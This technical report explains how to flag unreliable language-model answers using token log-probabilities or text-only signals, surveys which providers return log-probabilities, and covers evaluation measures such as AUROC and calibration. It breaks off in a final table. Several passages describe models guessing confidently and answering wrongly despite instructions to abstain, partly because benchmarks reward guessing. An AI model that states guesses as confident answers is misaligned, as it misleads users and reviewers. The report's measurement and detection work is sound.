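# Detecting unreliable language-model answers with and without token probabilities

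## Token probabilities and the signals available without them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Researchers call a fluent statement that is false or unsupported a *hallucination*, but in experiments the word usually means only a wrong answer. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, count any nonfactual content as a hallucination, and most studies grade each answer against a reference.

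Methods for detecting unreliable answers usually produce a *confidence score*, a number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. A company that puts thousands of customer questions to a model cannot have people check every reply, and Bouchard and Chauhan of CVS Health doubt that checking a random sample is enough where errors are dangerous. With a confidence score, the company can set a threshold and send reviewers only the answers that score below it.

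A confidence score takes the least extra computation when it uses the probabilities the model already computes for each word it writes. But companies mostly use commercial models through an API, which lets one program send a question to another and get a reply. Many APIs return the text without the probabilities, so their users have to estimate confidence some other way.

### How a model writes, and what a log-probability is

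A language model processes and generates text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the question and the text generated so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. The software then adds one token to the text, choosing either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities. These steps repeat until the software chooses a token that marks the end. Random draws can produce different answers to the same question.

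Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. The model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.80, "Sydney" 0.15, and all other tokens a combined 0.05. (These numbers are invented, and the example treats each city's name as one token.) The *log-probability* of a token, often called "logprob" in API documentation, is the natural logarithm of its probability, which is −0.22 for "Canberra" and −1.90 for "Sydney". A token with probability 1 has a log-probability of 0, and less likely tokens have more negative values.

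Most answers run to more than one token. If the model writes "Canberra" and then gives a probability of 0.90 to stopping there, the probability of the complete answer is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, here −0.22 − 0.11 = −0.33, which is more convenient when an answer has hundreds of tokens. For an answer made of tokens t₁ to tₘ:

log P(t₁ … tₘ) = log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

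The bar means "given": each term is the log-probability of a token given all the text before it, including the question.

### Why a spread-out distribution can signal an error

Suppose the user asks for the birthday of an obscure botanist. A model that never learned the date may spread its probability over much of the calendar, so that even the most likely date gets only 0.02, a log-probability of −3.91. Unless it has been trained to decline, it will still give a date, which will probably be wrong. The reader sees a confident sentence, but the date's low probability shows that the model had many other candidates.

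Most work on detecting unreliable answers builds on the intuition that hallucinations often occur where a model lacks the knowledge to answer reliably, and that this gap shows up as low certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) summarizes this intuition and cites earlier studies in which models that declined to answer when their certainty was low hallucinated less and withheld few good answers.

The model gives a date at all partly because of how developers train and test it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students taking a hard exam. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help, and developers tune their models to do well on such tests. On this account, the model may be uncertain even when its text doesn't show it, which is a good reason to look for uncertainty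 in the probabilities.

### Why the signal is imperfect

A token's probability measures how likely that token is to come next in a text, not whether the finished sentence is true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives lower bounds on how often a model that predicts text well must write falsehoods, even under ideal conditions. The probabilities can still be useful. In the botanist's case, a model can correctly spread its probability over many dates. It will then usually write a wrong date, but one to which it assigned a low probability.

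Errors are harder to catch when the model has concentrated its probability on something false. If "Sydney" had 0.95 in the example above, no arithmetic on the token probabilities would reveal the mistake. Such cases are fairly common. *HACK* (2025) examined questions that a model answered wrongly although it had the knowledge to answer them correctly. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and how certainty was measured. This range is not the share of all wrong answers that a confidence score would miss, because it excludes errors caused by a lack of knowledge, which should be easier to spot.

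Asking the same question again does not necessarily expose an error. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* found that some hallucinations are systematic, with the same falsehood recurring in different settings. *HACK* included semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of repeated answers, among its certainty measures, and some errors looked certain by that measure too. A user without token probabilities who samples five answers and gets "Sydney" every time is no better off than one who sees the token probability of 0.95.

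A right answer can also have a low probability, either because the question is ambiguous or because the model divides its probability between several good ways to begin, such as "Canberra", "The" and "It". In *HACK*, right answers scored higher than hallucinations at every threshold tested, but many right answers still had low certainty. A reviewer who relies on such scores will therefore spend some time checking answers that were correct.

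### What a user can see

How much of this a user can measure depends on their access to the model. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, distinguishes three levels of access. A *black-box* method uses only the text the model returns. A *gray-box* method also uses token probabilities. A *white-box* method uses the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers the network computes to get from the question to the next token.

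Papers use the labels "white-box", "gray-box" and "black-box" differently. Bouchard and Chauhan call methods that use token probabilities "white-box", while other papers call them "gray-box". Li and colleagues list semantic entropy as gray-box because their version uses the probabilities of the sampled answers, but Bouchard and Chauhan list it as black-box because their version only counts how many answers share each meaning. It is safer to check what data a method needs than to rely on its label.

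Reading a model's activations can improve detection. Li and colleagues report AUROC, the percent chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 50. On question answering with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, the best detector that read activations scored 82.0, against 76.0 for a simple score from token probabilities. The worst of the eight that read activations scored only 55.5, so access to activations doesn't guarantee good detection, and the best ones required training a small classifier first. This option is mostly limited to people who run the model themselves. For customers of a commercial API, the relevant comparison is between text with token probabilities and text alone.

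Three families of signal are available at those two levels:

- *Token scores* are calculations on the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, for instance the average of their logarithms.
- *Stated confidence* is what the model writes when the user asks how sure it is, such as "80%".
- *Agreement scores* measure how far the model's answers match when the user puts the same question several times.

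Only token scores and some hybrid methods require the provider to return probabilities. Li and colleagues tested a self-evaluation method in which the model judges whether its own answer is true or false, and the score is the probability of the token "False" rather than the written verdict.

### How often current models guess

Better models could make detecting unreliable answers unnecessary, by answering correctly or by admitting when they cannot. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tests for this with short factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model has no search tool and is told to answer only if it is confident, since abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades the reply. For example, the model is asked for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per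 short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while a reply that the model is not certain of the value counts as not attempted.

The firm's "hallucination rate" leaves the correct answers out and asks what the model did with the remaining questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the definition:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

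It is in effect a guessing rate: how often the model gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one.

The latest results vary widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from November, reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Astra also had the second-highest accuracy of any model on the same questions, so a model can answer many questions correctly and still often guess at the rest. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

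A guessing rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. Someone who has to flag bad answers needs to know what share of the answers actually given are wrong, and the firm's other figures allow a rough estimate. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Combined with the guessing rate, that fixes both numbers:

| Model | Guessing rate | Net score | Correct, of all questions | Incorrect, of all questions | Incorrect, of answers given |
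|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 46 | 48% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 54 | 58% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% | 48 | about 65% | about 17% | about 21% |

The last column ignores partially correct answers and is approximate because the published figures are rounded. Roughly one in five of the answers Opus 5.5 gave was wrong, even though it was instructed not to answer when unsure. The questions are deliberately hard and the model could not look anything up, so a typical business application should do better.

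The trend is mostly encouraging. In September, on the earlier version of the questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a guessing rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Older and newer rates are not strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis revised the set in October, removing questions that had become too easy or were already public, adding new ones and repairing ambiguous ones. The current set has 3,000 private questions, which each model answers once (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). The best net score was 4.8 in the original paper of November 2025 and is now 54 on a harder set. But the guessing rate rose again from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, from 50% to 59%, so a customer who upgrades to a more capable model cannot assume that it will guess less.

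### What a user loses when only text comes back

If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong and a team has time to review 200, picking answers at random will find about 40 of the errors. A perfect confidence score would let the team find all 200. Real scores fall somewhere in between, and each additional error the team finds is kept from reaching a customer.

When the API returns token probabilities, the team can use them to score an answer at no extra generation cost, as Bouchard and Chauhan note. When it returns only text, the team has to ask the model how confident it is, or pay for several more answers to every question and compare them. The team needs to know how many of the 200 errors these substitutes would miss that token probabilities would have caught, and how much the substitutes would add to the bill.

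## Which providers return token probabilities

Most leading commercial models do not return token probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 3 models and recent versions of xAI's Grok do not provide them, and Anthropic appears to offer none for Claude. Some of OpenAI's older and cheaper models still return them, though with faults. Companies that host *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, also return them.

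Availability changes every few months, and the official documentation does not cover every model. Some of this section therefore relies on tests that users described on the providers' forums.

### What a reply can contain

If an API supports log-probabilities, users can request them with an extra setting. The reply then includes, for each token of the answer, the log-probability of the *sampled token*, the one the software chose. Users can often also request the *top k alternatives*, the k most likely tokens at that position, and their log-probabilities. In the example of Australia's capital, the user sees −0.22 for the sampled token, "Canberra", and requesting the top two also shows −1.90 for "Sydney".

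The probabilities of the sampled tokens are enough to calculate the probability of a whole answer, but scores that measure how widely the model spread its probability also require the probabilities of alternative tokens.

### OpenAI

OpenAI added log-probabilities to its chat models in 2023. Its tutorial *Using logprobs* (2023), published that December and since revised, describes how to request up to five alternatives per token. In one example, GPT-4o mini sorted news headlines into four categories. It gave "Technology" a probability of almost 100% for a headline about a new smartphone. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, it chose "Art" with a probability of 97.2%, followed by "Sports" at 1.4%. The limit is now 20 alternatives, but users sometimes get fewer than they request, according to *Create a model response*, OpenAI's reference page for its newer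 Responses API.

*Reasoning models*, which write a long chain of working before their final answer, are the main exception. Users in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* trace the gap back to o1-preview, from September 2024. One of them had used log-probabilities to judge answers drawn from retrieved documents, and lost the signal on switching from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini. The API typically returns an error, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", which a user quotes in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*

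From GPT-5.1 on, developers can turn reasoning off in some models by setting the reasoning effort to "none", which makes at least some log-probabilities available. Users in the same thread, which ran until March 2026, tried this on four models, and all four returned the log-probability of the sampled token. GPT-5.1 also returned five alternatives, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 gave a server error when asked for two or more. A later request for 20 alternatives succeeded on GPT-5.4 but failed on GPT-5.4 mini.

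Structured output, a fixed format that another program can read, causes a different fault. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user wanted confidence scores for classification labels. GPT-5.1 returned nine log-probabilities for a plain reply but an empty list when the request required a fixed format. GPT-5.2 also returned an empty list, while GPT-4.1 handled the combination correctly. Developers often request labels in a fixed format, so the fault affects one of the simplest uses of a token score.

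Even GPT-4.1 does not always return token probabilities. In *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response*, Bryan Ryder reported that the logprobs field was sometimes empty, once after a prompt of about 50,000 tokens, and others saw the same with long prompts. A reply on OpenAI's behalf called the field "optional by design" and told developers to expect that it would sometimes be empty. A later reply promised a fix but gave no date.

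With GPT-6, access to log-probabilities again depends on whether the user can turn reasoning off. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, as supporting neither log-probabilities nor custom values for *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for log-probabilities unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", but GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra do. This implies that those three return log-probabilities with reasoning off, although OpenAI doesn't say so directly.

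OpenAI does not appear to have said whether GPT-6.2 Astra returns token probabilities. Its API reference shows the model's name next to a sample response with a log-probabilities field, but the sample is a generic template with placeholder values, so it doesn't establish whether this model returns them.

A user of the three models with a "none" setting therefore has to choose between reasoning and token probabilities. It would be a mistake to collect probabilities with reasoning off and attach them to answers given after reasoning, because the two modes can produce different answers.

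Several of the models that still return log-probabilities will soon disappear. The shutdown dates below come from OpenAI's *Create chat completion*.

| Model | What users get | Evidence | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Sampled token and alternatives, sometimes missing on long prompts | Official documents and user reports | January 14, 2027 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini | Nothing | User reports | December 11, 2026 |
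| GPT-5.1 | With reasoning off, sampled token and alternatives | User tests | April 1, 2027 |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | With reasoning off, sampled token; alternatives unreliable | User tests | None listed |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Probably log-probabilities with reasoning off | Implied by OpenAI's guide | None listed |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Nothing | Official documents | None listed |

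A team that relies on GPT-4o's log-probabilities has until mid-January to move to another model, which has costs of its own.

### Google

Google launched log-probabilities for Gemini in July 2025 but had withdrawn them from its newer models about a year later. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced the feature for Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI developers. Users could get log-probabilities for the sampled token and 1 to 20 alternatives. Dong asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to label a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant, and it chose "Neutral" with a log-probability of −0.0214, a probability of about 98%. The request combined log-probabilities with a fixed answer format, a combination that fails on GPT-5.1. Dong also recommended using log-probabilities to pick out uncertain answers for a person to review.

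Preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro returned log-probabilities at first. A user then reported on Google's developer forum, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, that requests that had worked until that day were failing with an error that the model did not support log-probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, on the same forum, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug or a decision. A reply in August 2026 said that the API no longer returns log-probabilities for "3.X models" and that this is "WAI" (working as intended).

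That answer doesn't settle whether Gemini 4 returns log-probabilities, so its users will have to test it. Reports about Gemini 2.5 conflict. One user stopped getting log-probabilities there too, while J_Kvt still got them from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Availability can also depend on the interface. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported an error from Gemini 2.0 Flash when using Google's interface for software written for OpenAI's API, and a reply confirmed that this interface did not yet support log-probabilities.

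Some users' requests began to fail overnight, which broke software that had been working. A review system that relies on token scores should have a black-box score ready as a fallback.

### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic also provides an interface for software written for OpenAI's API. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves their field empty. The page is recent enough to use Claude Opus 5.5 in its examples. It covers only this interface, but it doesn't list log-probabilities among the features for which developers should switch to the native Claude API, such as citations and prompt caching. Claude users should therefore plan to work from text alone. The compatibility interface also returns only one answer per request, so comparing five answers takes five requests.

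xAI once offered the sampled token and up to eight alternatives. xAI's *Chat Completions* still describes the setting but excludes Grok 4.20 and every newer model. SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* (2026), which use another name for the same company, date Grok 4.20 to March 10 and Grok 4.7 to September 21.

A program that requests log-probabilities from Claude or Grok 4.7 gets a normal reply without them rather than an error, so its developers may not notice that they are missing.

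### Companies that host open-weight models

Open-weight models are the most dependable source of token probabilities, because no provider can withdraw access to the probabilities. Anyone who runs such a model on their own hardware can read the probability of every token in its vocabulary, not just the 20 most likely.

Customers who rent an open-weight model from a hosting company get less probability data, but still more than most closed models offer. DeepInfra's *Log Probabilities* describes a feature that returns log-probabilities for the sampled token and up to 20 alternatives. It accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so a team can reuse existing code. DeepInfra's examples use DeepSeek-V3, an older model, so customers should test the model they intend to use. The evidence for two other hosts, Fireworks and Together, is indirect. LangChain, a software library that connects programs to many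 models, has a setting in both its Fireworks and Together modules for how many top log-probabilities each reply should include.

Using a closed model through another company is a less promising way to get token probabilities. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, warns that reasoning models do not accept all the settings that other chat models do. The log-probability field is empty in its sample replies from GPT-5, but this is weak evidence because the sample requests did not ask for log-probabilities.

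### Why providers withhold them

Detailed probability outputs can leak information about the model behind an API, and OpenAI restricted its API after researchers disclosed this in 2024. The same concern may explain the later withdrawals, but this is an inference, because no reason appears in OpenAI's release note for GPT-6 Astra, xAI's documentation or the reply on Google's forum.

Security is probably only part of the reason OpenAI restricts log-probabilities. The company still documents up to 20 alternative tokens for models that support them, and it removes both log-probabilities and custom temperature when reasoning is on, which suggests that the restriction is partly due to how it runs reasoning models. One forum user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* guessed that OpenAI dropped the feature because it already needed a separate calculation to hide information about special tokens.

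### A check before relying on the numbers

Because documentation and behavior differ, a team should test the exact model and settings it plans to use. A few dozen of its own prompts are enough for a first check if they include the longest ones and use the real answer format.

1. *Are the log-probabilities present in every reply?* The program should treat an empty field as a failure. Otherwise it may add up an empty list, get 0 and convert that into a probability of 1, so that answers with no data at all look completely certain.

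2. *Which tokens do they cover?* Joining the returned tokens should reproduce the answer exactly. If a model writes out its reasoning before the answer, the list may include tokens from both, and the user will have to separate them before calculating a score.

3. *How many alternatives come back?* The list often includes the sampled token itself, so a request for three may yield only two others. The probabilities at any position must add up to no more than 1. The sample reply in DeepInfra's documentation fails this test: its three values convert to 0.998, 0.242 and 0.021, a total of 1.26, so they are presumably invented. OpenAI users have also reported values of −9999, which look like placeholders and would ruin any average.

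4. *Does the API calculate them before or after applying temperature?* OpenAI does not specify this in its description of the setting. Lowering the temperature makes likely tokens likelier still. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "Canberra" would rise from 0.80 to about 0.97, and its log-probability from −0.22 to about −0.03. The user can send a question with a one-word answer at two temperatures and compare the values for the same first token. If they change clearly, a threshold chosen at one temperature won't work at another. If they don't, the API either reports the original values or ignores the temperature setting.

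5. *Are they stable?* Both OpenAI and xAI warn that identical requests can produce different results, even when the user fixes the *seed*, a number meant to make random choices repeatable. The user should send the same question 10 or 20 times and compare the log-probability of the same first token, since later tokens also depend on the text before them. If it varies between −0.2 and −0.4, a threshold of −0.3 will flag the same answer on some calls and pass it on others.

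## Building a labelled test and choosing the measures

To measure how much worse detection is without token probabilities, a team needs to grade a set of answers from its own system as right or wrong and compute each candidate confidence score for every answer. Published results are a poor substitute because the ranking of the scores changes with the task, the prompt and the grading method.

### Questions, answers and grades

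The questions should come from the team's own work. When Li and colleagues tested perplexity, a token score, on Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC was 83 out of 100 for tool calls but only 64 for summaries. The errors should also be ones the model made naturally. Some public tests use errors that researchers told a model to make, and these are much easier to spot. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained a classifier that scored 99.6% on such errors but only 66–69% on natural ones. (Their measure, F1, combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct.)

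For each question, the team saves one answer, generated with the prompt and settings it uses in production. It grades that answer by a fixed rule, such as whether it means the same as a reference answer. It then computes every score for the saved answer, using the log-probabilities returned with it for the token score. Li and colleagues store one main answer and five extra samples per question and use them for all their detectors. They exclude refusals, since these are neither right nor wrong.

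Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, state that the token score, the stated confidence and the grade must all refer to the same answer. When they computed the token score for the reference answer instead of the model's own, the average AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.783. Nobody could get this improvement in practice, because a user who had the reference answer would not need a score. Collecting stated confidence in a separate run is also risky, because the models' answers differed in wording on about 60% of questions between a prompt that asked for confidence and one that did not.

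### AUROC

To compute AUROC, the chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one, pair every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The right answer scores higher in every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

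AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving them all would leave it at 0.83. A team can therefore compare log-probabilities with stated percentages without converting either. But AUROC doesn't show where to set a threshold, and it covers every threshold, including many that no team would use.

### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches the actual accuracy, so that answers scored 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into bins by score, often ten of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

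ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

If a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.95 and 80 are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. If it gives another 100 a confidence of 0.55 and 50 are right, the gap is 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the two gaps, 0.10.

A low ECE does not make a score useful for finding errors. The model in this example is right 65% of the time, so a score of 0.65 for every answer would have an ECE of 0. It would also have an AUROC of 0.5, and a reviewer couldn't use it to decide which answers to check first.

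### Measures for a particular decision

An *accuracy-rejection curve* shows how accurate the remaining answers are as the team rejects more of the least confident ones. In the five-answer example, accuracy starts at 60%. Rejecting the answer with confidence 0.3 raises it to 75%. Rejecting the one at 0.6, which was right, lowers it to 67%, and rejecting the one at 0.7 raises it to 100%. Some papers summarize the curve with the area under it.

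A team with a limited number of reviewers may prefer to fix the *false-alarm rate*, the share of correct answers that the score flags, and measure the share of wrong answers it flags. Suppose a score flags half the wrong answers at a false-alarm rate of 10%. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, reviewers read 180 answers and find 100 errors. If only 20 are wrong, they read 108 and find 10. The AUROC could be the same in both cases, but in the second, over 90% of the answers they read are correct.

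| Decision | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Which score to develop further, before the threshold is known | AUROC |
| Which score finds most errors with the reviewers available | Share of errors caught at a fixed false-alarm rate |
| How many answers to withhold to reach a target accuracy | Accuracy-rejection curve |
| Whether to show users "80% sure", or to use the number in a cost calculation | Calibration, such as ECE |

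### How the prompt changes the comparison

Researchers who run an open-weight model can give it any text followed by a finished answer and record the probability of each token in the answer. These probabilities depend on the preceding text, so two studies can give the same answer very different token scores.

Kim and Kang measured how much this matters. They tested five open-weight models, with about 7 to 9 billion parameters each, on four sets of short questions about trivia, science, common misconceptions and general knowledge. Each of the 20 combinations of model and question set had 734 to 1,155 answers. Each model wrote its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. When Kim and Kang read the answer's token probabilities, they changed only the text before the answer, and kept the answer, the stated confidence and the grade fixed.

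| Text before the answer | Average token score | AUROC of token score | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| The question and an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 | 0.702 |
| The prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

Stated confidence looks much better than the token score in the first row and somewhat worse in the other two. The token score's AUROC rose from the first row to the last in all 20 combinations. In 8 of them, the two signals also switched ranks, by margins too large to be noise.

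A likely reason is that a model that sees only a question may be more likely to start a full sentence, such as "The capital of Australia is". The bare word "Canberra" then gets a low probability even if the model can answer correctly. Two of Kim and Kang's results fit this explanation. Most of the improvement came from the instruction to answer briefly, while the request for a probability changed the AUROC by only 0.002. And when they turned the science and general-knowledge questions into multiple choice, where both prompts asked for a single letter, the shift averaged only 0.043 and which signal was better never changed.

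The token score's average ECE was almost the same after the question alone (0.309, first row) and after the original prompt (0.308, last row). But the score was mostly too low after the question alone and too high in every combination after the original prompt, so which one is better calibrated depends on how often the model is right.

This may explain part of a disagreement between earlier studies. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities, while Ni and colleagues found in 2024 that token probabilities did better on less common questions. Kim and Kang reviewed twelve such comparisons, covering fifteen methods. Nine took the probability signal from a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and six from one that did. For four of the fifteen, the paper did not fully state which kind of prompt it used. But Kim and Kang did not rerun the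 earlier experiments, and the studies differ in other ways. For example, Tian and colleagues had no token probabilities, so they estimated probabilities from how often an answer appeared in ten samples.

The last row normally applies to customers of a commercial API, since the log-probabilities they receive come from the prompt that produced the answer. In that row, the token score outperformed stated confidence by 0.055 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.065). Studies that measure probabilities after a bare question will tend to understate what these customers lose when the provider withholds log-probabilities. The same shift appeared in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, but Kim and Kang did not test closed models, long answers or reasoning.

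### Setting a threshold and keeping it valid

A team should choose its threshold on one part of the graded answers and check it on another. It sorts the first part by score and finds the lowest threshold at which the accepted answers reach the target accuracy, or the highest at which reviewers can still read everything flagged. It then measures accuracy once on the held-out part. The accuracy on the first part will probably be too high, because the chosen threshold did well there partly by luck. Li and colleagues use 60% of the answers for training, 20% for choices such as the threshold and 20% for the final test, with the same proportion of errors in each part. A team that trains nothing can split its answers in half.

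Even a held-out result can be imprecise. If 4 of 200 accepted answers are wrong, the measured error rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 5%.

If the team needs actual probabilities, it can *recalibrate* the score by fitting a curve that maps each score to the accuracy observed at that score. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve. Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down, which is more flexible but needs more data. Neither method can fix a score that often ranks wrong answers above correct ones.

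The conversion is only valid for the prompt on which the team fitted it. Kim and Kang fitted isotonic curves to token scores read after one prompt, then applied them to scores for the same answers read after another. They measured the result by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The curves scored 0.170 to 0.196 on the prompt they were fitted to and about 0.32 on the other, which is worse than the 0.25 from always giving 50% confidence.

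The team should therefore repeat the exercise whenever it changes the model or the prompt, or when users start asking different kinds of questions. Between changes, it should keep grading a small random sample of the answers it accepted, because reviewing only flagged answers doesn't show how many errors passed the threshold.

### Scores with few distinct values

When models state their confidence, they tend to use the same few round numbers, a practical weakness that AUROC can hide. In a study from Amazon, *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked Qwen3-32B to label about 870 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model stated only eight different confidence values, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of the sentences.

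A threshold must put all answers with the same score on the same side. In this test, one threshold rejected 23.6% of the answers and left the rest 97.9% accurate. To reach its target of 98%, the team would have to move to the next possible threshold, which rejected 39.7% and left the rest 98.7% accurate.

The example is somewhat extreme, because by the study's figures one more right answer would have met the target with 23.6% rejected. A team can also send a random part of the tied group to review. On the same figures, this would reach 98% on average after rejecting about 26%, but it ignores which of the tied answers are more likely to be wrong.

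Merdjanovska and colleagues used token probabilities to compute a finer confidence score. They averaged over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using only the number it wrote, such as "95". This produced at least 630 distinct values on each dataset, and meeting the 98% target on the film reviews required rejecting 28.1%. Averaged over four datasets, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve rose from 0.713 to 0.736, but AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, which suggests that the method mostly added thresholds and improved the ranking only a little. Users without token probabilities can average the stated confidence of four replies, which achieved an area of 0.734 but takes four times the computation. The token probability of the label itself had an AUROC of 0.623 here, lower than that of stated confidence, so not every use of token probabilities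 helps.

Agreement scores have the same problem, because five samples can produce only a handful of different scores. This can also make comparisons of published areas under accuracy-rejection curves misleading. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when the team rejects every answer. If most answers share the top score, a straight line from the last real threshold to that end point adds area for accuracy that no threshold achieves. When Merdjanovska and colleagues replaced straight lines with steps, the area for the agreement score fell from 0.808 to 0.683, and the method dropped from first to last among five.

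### Grading errors and answer length

Few teams can grade thousands of answers by hand, so most use a program. Of the 67 papers Ilia and Aziz (2026) reviewed in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, 61 graded answers automatically, and only 14 of those compared the grades with human judgment.

Grading errors that have nothing to do with the confidence score pull AUROC toward 0.5. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive a formula for this case that simplifies to:

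measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

Here a is the share of answers graded right that are actually right, and b is the share graded wrong that are actually wrong. If both are 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74. A lead of 0.05 over another score shrinks to 0.04, though the better score still comes out ahead on average. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) gives a matching formula for the average case, with a warning that the effect is much larger in the worst case.

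Grading errors distort the results more when they correlate with the score being tested, and answer length is a common cause of that correlation. Multiplying token probabilities gives longer answers lower scores. ROUGE-L, a popular grading method that measures word overlap with a reference answer, also tends to mark long answers down. A correct answer written as a long sentence may therefore get both a low token score and a grade of "wrong", and the test would then wrongly count the low score as a detected error.

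Santilli and colleagues compared seven grading methods on four models and four datasets, and had people grade 450 answers. With the word-overlap methods, answer length alone was competitive with real confidence scores. When a language model did the grading, length ranked last. The language-model graders also agreed most closely with the human graders.

The choice of grader can change whether token scores or agreement scores perform better. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested Mistral 7B on questions from Google searches. Under ROUGE-L, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 and semantic entropy 0.836. With a language model as grader, perplexity's AUROC fell to 0.584, while semantic entropy's fell only to 0.729. On Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity's AUROC hardly changed on the same questions, from 0.709 to 0.700, so a team cannot correct old results by subtracting a fixed amount.

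Poor grading hurts the best confidence scores most. Ilia and Aziz compared seven confidence scores using human grades and then automatic ones. The best score often ranked between fourth and sixth with poor graders, but usually stayed first or second with good ones.

Automatic grading can work well for short answers. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), a language-model grader agreed with each of two people on 96% to 99% of 200 answers per model, about as often as the two people agreed with each other. A team can run the same check on a random 200 of its own answers. It should also check whether the disagreements cluster among long answers or at one end of the confidence scale, because such clusters can reorder the scores. Using different models for grading and for producing the confidence is safer, because shared errors could inflate the result,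 as Santilli and colleagues point out.

### How many questions a test needs

A measured AUROC would differ with another set of questions. A standard approximation gives these rough 95% margins when the AUROC is near 0.75 and a fifth of the answers are wrong. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.8 between the two measured AUROCs, and the margin is wider if the correlation is lower.

| Questions | Wrong answers | Margin for one AUROC | Margin for the gap between two scores |
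|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | ±0.08 | ±0.05 |
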